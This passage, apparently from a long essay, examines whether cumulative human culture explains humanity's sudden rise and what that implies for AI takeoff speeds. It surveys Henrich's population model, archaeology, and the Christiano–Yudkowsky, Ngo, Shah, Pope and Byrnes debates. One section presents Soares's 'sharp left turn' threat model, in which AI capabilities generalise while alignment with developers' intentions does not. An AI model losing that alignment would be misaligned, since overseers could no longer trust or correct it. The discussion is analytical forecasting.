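Whether a skill improves or decays can also depend on the number of learners. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, models a group of N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment.

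Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme values. In this distribution, the best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N. The average copy then differs from the best person's skill by −α + 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant. Adding the two gives the change in average skill per generation:

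Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if Δz is positive, which requires the number of learners to exceed

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

When α/β is 7, the critical population is about 616. Raising α/β by one multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. The following table gives the change in skill, in units of β, for two group sizes.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
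|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, a skill with a difficulty of 7 keeps improving, though more slowly, while a skill with a difficulty of 8 begins to decay. This happens because the smaller group has fewer chances of producing someone who does better than the current expert, not because its members have become less intelligent. No one in this model ever makes an exact copy, so a large enough group can accumulate skill even when its members copy badly.

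### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had such simple technology when Europeans arrived. People had walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of the about 4,000 people living there at European contact were effective learners of a given skill. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers.

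The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians lost some technology after their isolation. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly in the meantime, as the model predicts for skills that are easier to learn.

Some archaeologists argue that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their environment. Henrich replies with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh. Its people used bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing, and they had stayed in contact with larger populations to the north.

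However, the Tasmanian record is open to dispute. Fish bones disappear from it about 3,800 years ago, which Henrich takes as a sign that people stopped fishing, but the archaeologist Everett Bassett suggests that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich reasonably points out that never developing fishing would be as puzzling as losing it. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review that found no overall decline, because Tasmanians made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after their isolation. If the review is right, the case does not show a shrinking population losing its most complex skills.

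### Objections to the population model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert in the whole population. In simulations where everyone learns only from a parent, or copies the most common behaviour, larger populations don't become more skilled. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a group that gets worse at a skill will switch to a simpler one. If disease kills some of a group's net fishers, the survivors could practise more, or accept smaller catches because they have fewer people to feed.

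Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best expert a fraction q of the time and a parent the rest of the time, Henrich's formula multiplies the whole change in skill, Δz, by q. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

This result requires children to copy their parents with no average loss. If they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, the loss stays the same but the benefit of choosing the best person shrinks to qβ ln N. The critical population is then exp((α/β − 0.577)/q). For a difficulty of 7, that is about 1,260 people when q is 0.9 and about 380,000 when q is 0.5. How often people learn from experts therefore matters much more than the reply implies.

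Henrich and colleagues have a better answer in the evidence on how people learn. They argue that children in small societies usually learn from their parents first, then copy someone else if that person is clearly better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people learn from great hunters and respected shamans. If so, learning from parents is only a starting point. Vaesen's own earlier tests, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), also partly favoured Henrich. Henrich's model largely held up under more cautious assumptions, though a related model by Powell and colleagues didn't.

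Evidence from real societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Other comparisons by Collard and various co-authors found no such relationship. Henrich and colleagues respond that those comparisons counted only the people in each group, while the model concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours. This is correct, but it makes the model difficult to refute until someone measures how widely information is shared.

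The effect of population size can also depend on how complexity is measured. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size mattered much less in such models when they defined complexity by how strongly a tool's parts depend on one another.

Experiments don't settle whether larger populations accumulate more improvements either. The 2024 review cites studies in which larger or partly connected groups did. But in the 2019 experiment, paper planes flew further over successive generations when people could study one earlier plane, and not when they could study two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory. Even when the planes improved, they improved only about as much as those made by people working alone. Population size probably matters for skills that are hard to learn, but the evidence doesn't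 show that it set off the human takeoff.

### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

Many animals have culture in the basic sense that they learn behaviour from one another. Lewis and Laland cite 39 traditions that are common in some groups of wild chimpanzees and absent from others. Because a clever chimpanzee might be able to invent any of these on its own, many researchers thought that only humans could learn skills they could not have invented on their own.

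Two 2024 experiments count against that view. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees a problem that they failed to solve on their own. After the researchers taught some chimpanzees the solution, others learned it from them. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a similar result with a puzzle box that bees had to open in two steps. In earlier experiments, some untrained bees had solved simpler tasks, such as pulling a string, by themselves. The new box was modelled on one for cockatoos that gave no reward until the last lock was open, so an animal would be unlikely to find the solution by chance.

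These results make it unlikely that the human threshold was simply the ability to learn something one couldn't invent. But in both experiments people supplied the first solution. In the wild an animal would have to find it, and others would have to learn it, keep it and add to it. A single round of learning doesn't show that a group can do all of that repeatedly.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative or because people copy accurately. Other species can accumulate some changes, but the range of things they can pass on is limited, whereas people can keep adding new kinds of tool, idea and institution. If this is right, the important threshold was crossed when culture no longer had a limit on what it could contain. Better copying alone would raise such a limit without removing it. In the earlier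 example, increasing the fidelity of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 raised the limit from 6 steps to 68.

### When human culture began to accumulate

Stone tools are the longest record of human skill. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the oldest known examples, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago. The Oldowan, a tradition of striking simple flakes from a larger stone, began about 2.9 million years ago. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people forgot how to make stone tools.

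If toolmakers passed on this knowledge without a break, they kept it for a very long time without adding much, so retention alone was not enough for a takeoff. But the archaeological record can't prove that they passed it on, because someone who reinvented a simple flake would leave much the same evidence as someone who learned to make it from others.

Researchers disagree about when accumulation began. Lewis and Laland report that many archaeologists see it in the handaxes of *Homo erectus*, from about 1.8 million years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. By then people were making tools with several parts, such as stone-tipped spears, and stone tools that modern volunteers struggle to learn to make alone or just by watching.

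Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) tried to make the comparison more exact by measuring the complexity of stone toolmaking over the past 3.3 million years. They used toolmaking experiments and the tools of other primates as a baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture. Ancient methods became clearly more complex than this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. Accumulation seems to have become visible in stone around then, but it could have begun earlier in materials that rot, such as wood and hide.

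Change became much faster after handaxes disappeared between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) finds this acceleration hard to explain if people had learned to make handaxes in the same way as later tools, and considers whether a change in the brain might have caused it. But signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. Groups that repeatedly gained and lost knowledge could produce this pattern, which is hard to explain by a change in the brain around 100,000 years ago.

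Such losses might also help to explain the long delay between modern-sized brains and farming. If knowledge grew by 0.1% in each 25-year generation, it would double about every 17,000 years, which archaeologists might easily miss. But over the 288,000 years between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms, it would multiply about 100,000 times. Foragers' tools show no growth on that scale, so growth was probably slower still for most of that time, or losses kept cancelling it out.

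### Hanson's growth modes

More knowledge can also increase the number of people who carry and extend it. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) presents a model in which a small increase in population produces a disproportionately large increase in the number of cultural traits. Some new traits let the land support more people, who then add to the culture. This feedback could turn slow accumulation into a takeoff.

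Hanson makes a similar argument from economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, he argues that machines with human-level intelligence could bring a more dramatic change than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes his division of the past into perhaps five eras of steady growth, first of the universe, then of brains, hunting, farming and industry. Each era gave way suddenly to one that grew 60 to 250 times as fast.

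Hanson connects the faster eras of human history with better ways of finding and sharing innovations. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he says that growth slows as people use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy speeds it up by letting them explore more innovations. Farming could have helped the second effect outweigh the first by letting more people live close together, and writing could have helped by preserving what they learned.

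He also suggests why some transitions were more abrupt than others. In an early message, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he notes that farming largely replaced hunting, which made the change sharp, while industry worked alongside farming and grew more smoothly.

If another transition followed the pattern of the last two, Hanson expects the world economy to go from doubling every 15 years or so to doubling every week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months, which would still be extremely fast. The bigger problem is that two transitions, though they show that growth has changed speed dramatically before, are too few to predict when it will do so again or by how much.

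### How this loop differs from self-improvement

Cultural growth resembles recursive self-improvement because each gain can make the next one easier. Writing helped people preserve the knowledge that led to printing, and printing helped them spread the knowledge that led to better machines.

The main difference is that an AI research loop can produce better researchers, while people kept much the same brains and mostly improved what they knew and how they shared it. Each newborn still had to learn language and basic skills, so part of every round of improvement took years, however much the group knew. Printing could produce a thousand copies of a book in the time it took to write out one, but it couldn't speed up learning the contents nearly as much.

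## Whether the human case is evidence about AI

Whether brains or culture made the larger difference, humans went from living much like other apes to building nuclear reactors within a few million years. Many people infer that something similar could happen to machines. The inference has three premises:

1. Humans gained vast new abilities after a biological change that was small by the standards of evolution.
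2. A small change to the design of a mind can therefore open up many new domains at once.
3. AI developers could come across such a change.

If all three are true, AI systems might go from narrow usefulness to general intelligence with little warning. The fossil and archaeological records cast some doubt on the human part of this argument, since farming and writing came hundreds of thousands of years after brains reached modern size. But AI researchers mostly argue about whether even an abrupt change in humans would be any evidence about AI.

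The human case would tell us very little about timing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the 7 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated are a small part of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animal appeared. The same share of the 70 years or so since AI research began is about one year. If we count from the origin of life, roughly 3.8 billion years ago, it is about seven weeks. We have no good reason to prefer either starting point, and the essay calls the comparison forced.

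### What natural selection favoured

Christiano's 2018 essay explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees without assuming any threshold in the design of minds. Natural selection hardly favoured making technology, doing science or accumulating culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills may have gone unused. If conditions changed and selection began to favour these skills, they could have improved quickly. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

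Two limits of natural selection make the explanation more plausible. It can't favour a skill for its usefulness to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know even when their group gains a lot.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this with a company that improves its products for years but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, although the products are the same as the day before.

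AI companies are unlikely to make that mistake, because they constantly check whether their systems are useful. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to improve steadily. If general intelligence is valuable, developers should accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so it should appear early in a weak form and then improve. He suspected that developers could already have built a system able to learn anything given enough time, but hadn't because it would have been very slow.

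Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors had to master. People can do it with brains that natural selection shaped for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Since natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up many domains. He thinks there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

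He granted that generality would probably develop somewhat differently if people selected for it, and that the first general AI might well be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason for it to stay weak for years. Its developers could give it 100 times as much computing power, and it might already have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

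The two accounts are compatible up to a point. A small change could open up many domains, as Yudkowsky thinks, and still have gone unused for millions of years because it brought no immediate benefit. They disagree about whether there are intermediate designs that would already be very valuable. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. This would be strong evidence against such designs if natural selection had favoured impact all along. It didn't, so the absence of a partly industrialised ape species is little evidence about what developers would find if they looked for valuable intermediate designs.

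*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends a weaker version of Yudkowsky's inference. It describes a landscape in which each point is a possible brain and the height is that brain's intelligence. Evolution moves through the landscape in small steps, so if a few steps led to a large rise in intelligence, the landscape must contain cliffs, whatever natural selection favoured at the time. A search that always takes the steepest way up may even be more likely to meet a cliff than one that wanders.

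A reply to that essay points out that evolution may not have selected for intelligence until quite late, and that intelligence may then have increased gradually once it became an advantage. The increase would look sudden only because so little had happened before it. This seems right, and it makes the human case weak evidence for abrupt thresholds. The essay itself treats the human case as only a small amount of positive evidence.

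### How far the human case can move a forecast

Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case, however striking it is. The limit depends on how probable the explanation seemed before we saw the evidence.

If small changes can sometimes make a mind vastly more capable, we might expect to see a species become far more capable than its relatives, as ours did. This could also happen without such jumps if natural selection began to favour different skills. Let p be the probability of it happening if jumps are impossible. The human case is then at most 1/p times as likely if jumps are possible as it is if they aren't, so it can multiply the odds that they are possible by at most 1/p.

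For someone who initially gave a 20% chance to the idea that minds can jump, the limits are as follows.

| Probability of Christiano's explanation (p) | Largest multiplication of the odds | Highest justified probability after seeing the human case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71% |

Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that p is often low for theories that explain away the few awkward facts we have. That is a sensible general warning, but this theory has some independent support. Ngo notes that invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because mates prefer it, can both produce sudden biological change. He thinks it more reasonable to attribute such changes to a change in what succeeds than to a species quickly getting much better at surviving in the same environment. If p is around a half, the human case can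 at most double the odds.

### Whether developers would overlook a simple change

Christiano's argument also depends on developers doing better than natural selection did. Ngo therefore divided it into two questions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI systems. He warned that both questions were very hard to make precise.

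His first estimate depends on why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considered three explanations.

| Explanation | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | One skill may become much more valuable once others are in place |
| Natural selection didn't directly favour the skills | 45% | Little reason to expect a jump if developers select for usefulness |
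| The skills are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Important skills may arrive quickly once a system has what they require |

The explanation that fits Christiano's argument has some support, since language is no use to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. But Ngo observed that many kinds of altruism overcame similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He still considered this explanation the most likely because he could imagine breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills and succeeding within a few thousand years.

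A commenter multiplied Ngo's figures to argue that he should have been 85% confident that Christiano's argument fails. If the argument needs a yes to both questions, the chance that it is right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. This assumes that the answers are independent. If they aren't, the chance that it fails could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff because he was four steps into an argument, criticising a reply to an analogy that supported a claim about self-improvement. At each step he became less sure that the dispute was about the right thing.

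Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the questions themselves. He thought some simple changes would obviously make chimpanzees better at accumulating culture, since humans evolved somehow. In his view, the target of selection matters, not how skilfully it is pursued. He argued that even developers whose methods were as crude as natural selection would make fairly continuous progress in usefulness if they kept choosing the more useful system.

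Shah gave the example of a physicist who learns some abstract algebra to understand relativity better, and picks it up quickly because of their practice with physics. The physicist's skill at algebra would rise suddenly, but it would be odd to attribute this to an earlier oversight, because the physicist had never been trying to learn algebra. Similarly, Shah would not describe the late arrival of human culture as a mistake by evolution.

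Ngo replied that culture eventually contributes so much to survival that we could equally describe natural selection as pursuing fitness badly. He also proposed a thought experiment in which we breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more continuous than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap like ours.

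Shah seems right that what a search aims for matters more than how well it searches, but AI training doesn't aim directly at usefulness. Ngo suggests that developers may train AI systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the resulting skills generalise, as they did with GPT-3. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* likewise predicts that developers will keep using narrow stand-ins for intelligence because nobody has a good measure of it. An ability that none of these tasks rewards could then go undeveloped for years, much as culture did in chimpanzees.

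Christiano had already conceded that such shifts often happen within a single training process, but his claim was about the whole field, where developers compare finished systems and notice what customers find useful. Those comparisons should catch many oversights within months. They are less reliable for an ability that is worth little until a system has several others, because the first developers to try it would see no benefit and might give up.

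AI researchers have also missed important ideas before. Ngo's example is the field's dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. A delay like this matters more if the idea gains value as computers improve. Suppose an old method's performance equals the available computing power, c, while a new one's equals c^1.5. If developers find the new method when c is 4, performance rises from 4 to 8. If they find it when c is 100, performance rises from 100 to 1,000. Ngo thought recent AI research might fit this pattern, though he was very unsure.

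Correcting even a large oversight needn't cause an equally large jump in usefulness. People can do the parts of a job that an AI system can't, so an incomplete system can still be worth a lot. A wild animal has no such help, so it has to be fairly good at everything it needs to do to survive. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic value to grow more smoothly than the human case suggests, at least while people and AI systems work together.

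### Soares's sharp left turn and Pope's reply

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) uses the human case to predict a "sharp left turn". He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in domains far from their training, including domains that let them reshape the world. He also expects that their alignment, meaning their tendency to do what their developers intend, will not carry over to these domains.

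Soares says he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, which could be one route to general intelligence but wasn't the human one. He notes that humans sharply raised the records for flying speed, altitude and cargo carried, so the break in the trend is visible on ordinary measures. He also expects AI systems to learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different training tasks, which would draw them towards general ability.

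The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that our ancestors made their leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive, so people could begin to build on it.

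Pope estimates that culture gains information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. A brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. The estimate assumes that each brain update is worth at least as much as a genetic one and that one part in 10,000 of a generation's learning survives. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly throughout, with no jump in individual ability, while progress accelerated once people began passing on more of what they learned.

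AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, not millions of small ones that they delete after slightly adjusting the design. Researchers have tried training systems with an inner loop that learns and an outer loop that adjusts the learner. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, whereas the ratio in Pope's account of evolution is in the billions. Later work achieved about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop's computing.

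Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes little computing power. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11%, of what the newest one uses. Even if developers could reuse all of that work, they would gain very little compared with Pope's factor of 100,000.

This part of the argument is strong. His account of human history is weaker, because his arithmetic implies takeoffs that never happened. If a brain makes 1.2 billion updates in a generation, culture should match genetic evolution as soon as one part in 1.2 billion of that learning passes to the next generation. A young chimpanzee that learns a local way of using tools surely gets more than that from its elders, but chimpanzees haven't taken off. Our ancestors had to keep adding to what they passed on, as well as passing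 it on.

A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that humans have had at least two sharp left turns. Pope explains how modern human behavior arose, but not why abilities rose sharply again once enough behaviorally modern people were living together. Cultural accumulation can explain the second rise if larger populations and better ways of keeping knowledge sped up that accumulation more than once. In that case, preserving knowledge beyond one lifetime was only one of several accelerations, and AI training could already have that gain with others still to come.

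Pope concludes that if we understand why the human leap happened, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI. This follows, but we don't understand the cause well enough to apply the conclusion with confidence. Pope still thinks AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by contributing to AI research, or by seeking out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly free a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it.

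### What AI systems may still lack

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, replied to Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope describes only part of what made human culture powerful. Progress in science or technology requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. AI systems can take in and pass on many ideas, but Byrnes doubted that the publicly available models of early 2025 could do much selecting and building without people.

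He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. An AI system can do something similar with a proof assistant, a program that checks whether a formal proof is correct. But people built mathematics without proof assistants, because they could often tell whether an idea made sense, and they got better at this with practice. Nobody has an equivalent checker for law, military strategy or running a business.

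Byrnes therefore argues that new data would not be the main limit on an AI system's progress. Someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. In many fields, some researchers have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of data. So an AI system that became much better at judging ideas could advance quickly without gathering data much faster than people do.

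In his view, AI was weakest at retaining what it had worked out. When a person realises a belief is wrong, they can drop it for good, and later textbooks can leave it out. An AI model that found a mistake during a conversation could use the correction there, but its permanent knowledge would stay the same until developers retrained it. In that narrow respect, a conversation with an AI model resembles the life of an animal without culture, since most of what the model learns is lost at the end.

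Byrnes acknowledged that AI systems might acquire all these abilities within a year. Judging by the 2026 evidence on research judgement, they can now select ideas to some extent, but not yet reliably enough to do so without human involvement.

If AI systems learn to select and accumulate ideas in any field, Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. A commenter on his essay was more optimistic, expecting abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation of models, unless recursive self-improvement occurs. Byrnes replied, admittedly uncharitably, that this amounts to predicting there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. Smooth progress so far can't show whether one will come, as with other thresholds whose location nobody knows.

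### Only a species that crossed can ask

The human case is also a biased sample. If intelligence like ours almost never evolves, the few species that have it will still find that it evolved on their planet. Our existence proves that evolution can produce such a mind, but it may be no evidence of how easily it does so.

Suppose a technological species evolves on either one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion. In either case, we would expect a large enough universe to contain somebody who could ask which is true. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of all the observers who actually exist, so our existence gives us no reason to prefer either possibility. Under the rival self-indication assumption, we should favour possibilities with more observers. With the same number of suitable planets, the first possibility has 100 million times as many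 technological species, so our existence strongly favours it.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the inference from evolution can hold despite the bias. Even under the self-sampling assumption, we can look at abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, because our existence didn't depend on them. Ravens are an example, since their last common ancestor with apes lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Such cases suggest that complex learning isn't extremely hard to evolve, but they can't show this for the final step to human-level intelligence, which happened only in our lineage.

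The bias affects our estimate of how likely the human rise was, but not of how sudden it was, because a gradual rise would also have produced observers. It could still hide a freak accident. Shah mentions the possibility that one extraordinarily lucky mutation changed 50 things at once and that culture needed all 50. We couldn't dismiss this just because it is improbable, since nobody would be around to notice the countless planets where it didn't happen. But it isn't the best explanation, because if evolution can also reach human intelligence through many small, useful changes, far more species will get there that way, and we are probably one of them.

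### What each explanation supports

If a small change in individual brains made our ancestors generally intelligent, the human case is evidence for a jump in level in AI. The consequences could also arrive much sooner than they did for humans. People with modern brains had to develop farming, writing and science from scratch, while AI systems train on the written results. An AI system that acquired the missing ability could use that knowledge immediately.

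If natural selection simply began to favour intelligence late, the human case gives little reason to expect a jump in anything that developers measure and reward. Sudden gains would be more likely in abilities that developers don't measure or that become useful only in combination. The strength of this argument depends on how closely training tasks reflect the usefulness that developers want.

If our ancestors started progressing rapidly because their culture began to accumulate, the human case is evidence for a change in the rate of progress. The archaeological record fits cultural accumulation better than a sudden change in brains, though both may have contributed. AI training already starts from accumulated human knowledge, so AI can't repeat the whole gain that humans got from accumulation. The remaining gain would come from AI systems keeping and building on what they discover themselves,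 and its size depends on how much of that learning is currently lost.

If the human rise was mainly luck, it still shows that a general mind is possible and can transform the world without redesigning itself, but it gives no reason to think that developers will find the necessary change easily. Developers have advantages that evolution lacked, including human intelligence as a working example to study, although people still understand rather little about how it works.

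## Whether one missing component could produce general intelligence

AI systems can already write programs, explain tax law and help with research, so they may lack only one part of what general intelligence requires. Adding that part could cause a jump in intelligence, as some researchers think a small change to the brain did in our ancestors, but this depends largely on how the parts of a mind combine.

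### Parts that multiply and parts that substitute

Suppose a mind has five parts, perhaps perception, concepts, planning, memory and the ability to check its own reasoning. Each is scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (perfect), and four of them score 0.9. We can model the mind's output as the product of the five scores if every part depends on all the others, but the average is a better model if the parts can substitute for one another.

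| Score of the fifth part | Output if parts multiply | Output if parts substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

A system with four excellent parts is useless without the fifth if the parts' contributions multiply. If the parts can substitute for one another, the system is already useful with four, and adding the fifth makes it only a quarter better.

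A jump also requires the last part to go from missing to nearly complete in a short time. If its score rises gradually over several years, output rises gradually too, even when output is the product of the parts' scores. Human help can also make the jump smaller. If a person does the missing part's work at a quality of 0.5, the system and the person together produce 0.33, and replacing the person with a part that scores 0.9 less than doubles that output.

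Yudkowsky thinks AI is more like the multiplying case. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he rejects the assumption that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights has 95% of the finished system's intelligence. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added only a little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. In his sketch of how human intelligence might have arisen, chimpanzees already had perception, some control over imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and humans added reflection.

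He offers that list only as an illustration, and it shows that the effect of a missing component depends as much on the task as on the mind. Chimpanzees find food and raise young well without whatever humans added. They score close to zero only on tasks such as building a reactor, where having most of the required abilities is no use.

### Universal machines

Logic circuits are an undisputed example of a system in which adding one type of part greatly expands what a designer can build. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The following table shows how many rules for turning inputs into a single output can be built from these gates.

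| Number of inputs | All possible rules | Rules from AND and OR | Rules from AND, OR and NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 18 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 166 | 65,536 |

In a circuit built only from AND and OR gates, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0, however many gates the circuit has. Adding one simple component, the NOT gate, removes this limit.

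Computational universality is a similar property of whole machines. In 1936 Turing described a simple device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He showed that one such device can imitate any other if it is given a description of the other as a program. People can therefore write a new program for each kind of calculation instead of building a new machine.

The physicist David Deutsch extends the idea to minds. He thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything that can be explained, and that this separates general intelligence from narrow AI. According to *The universality misconception in AI* (2025), a post critical of Deutsch, on his view specialised abilities "round down to zero" by comparison. The post argues that intelligence comes in degrees, and that people aren't literally universal because no finite system can handle unlimited complexity.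 It adds that specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, would remain valuable after general AI arrived.

The point about finite systems doesn't seem decisive. Every real computer has limited memory, but engineers still treat it as universal because they can add memory without changing the design. Deutsch could say the same about a person with a notebook. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a proof about minds comparable to Turing's proof about machines, or even an agreed test for whether a mind is a universal explainer.

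Universality is all-or-nothing, but it implies very little about speed or usefulness, so a universal machine can still be useless for almost everything. A bookkeeper with enough paper could run GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so at ten seconds per multiplication, the first token would take about 475 years. Universality also guarantees only that a program exists for any calculation that is possible at all, and finding that program may be the hard part.

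### Weak universal systems and more computers

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, uses a similar point to argue against a sudden takeoff. He expects developers to seek out general intelligence early, even at a high cost, so the first universal systems should be weak. He contrasts this with the tempting picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks, in which AI becomes universal only when the handicap reaches zero.

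A late jump would therefore need a key insight without which nobody could achieve universality, however much they spent. Christiano doubts that one exists. He thinks such insights are uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications, which seem the closest comparison, have depended on them relatively little.

Yudkowsky accepts that the first universal system may be weak, but not that it would stay weak for years once developers gave it 100 times as much computing power. He also gives examples of technologies that depended on a key insight, including nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Another of his examples, DeepMind's protein-shape prediction program AlphaFold 2, greatly surprised specialists by combining many ideas that had precedents elsewhere in AI. It therefore illustrates a jump that came from putting the parts together rather than from a single missing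 insight.

How quickly developers could supply the extra computing power depends on how much of their existing computing power the first universal system already uses. If a company tests the method on 1% of its computers, it can provide a 100-fold increase within days by stopping other work. If the system already uses all of them, the company has to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take almost four years.

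On Christiano's argument, the first universal system would be expensive because developers would have spent heavily on universality, which leaves less room for a sudden increase. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger if the method is a surprise, because nobody would have spent much on it before it worked, and a company might have plenty of spare computing power to give it.

### How often other technologies have jumped

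*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, investigates how common sudden jumps are in the history of technology. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the last 200 units would represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump would count as 95 years.

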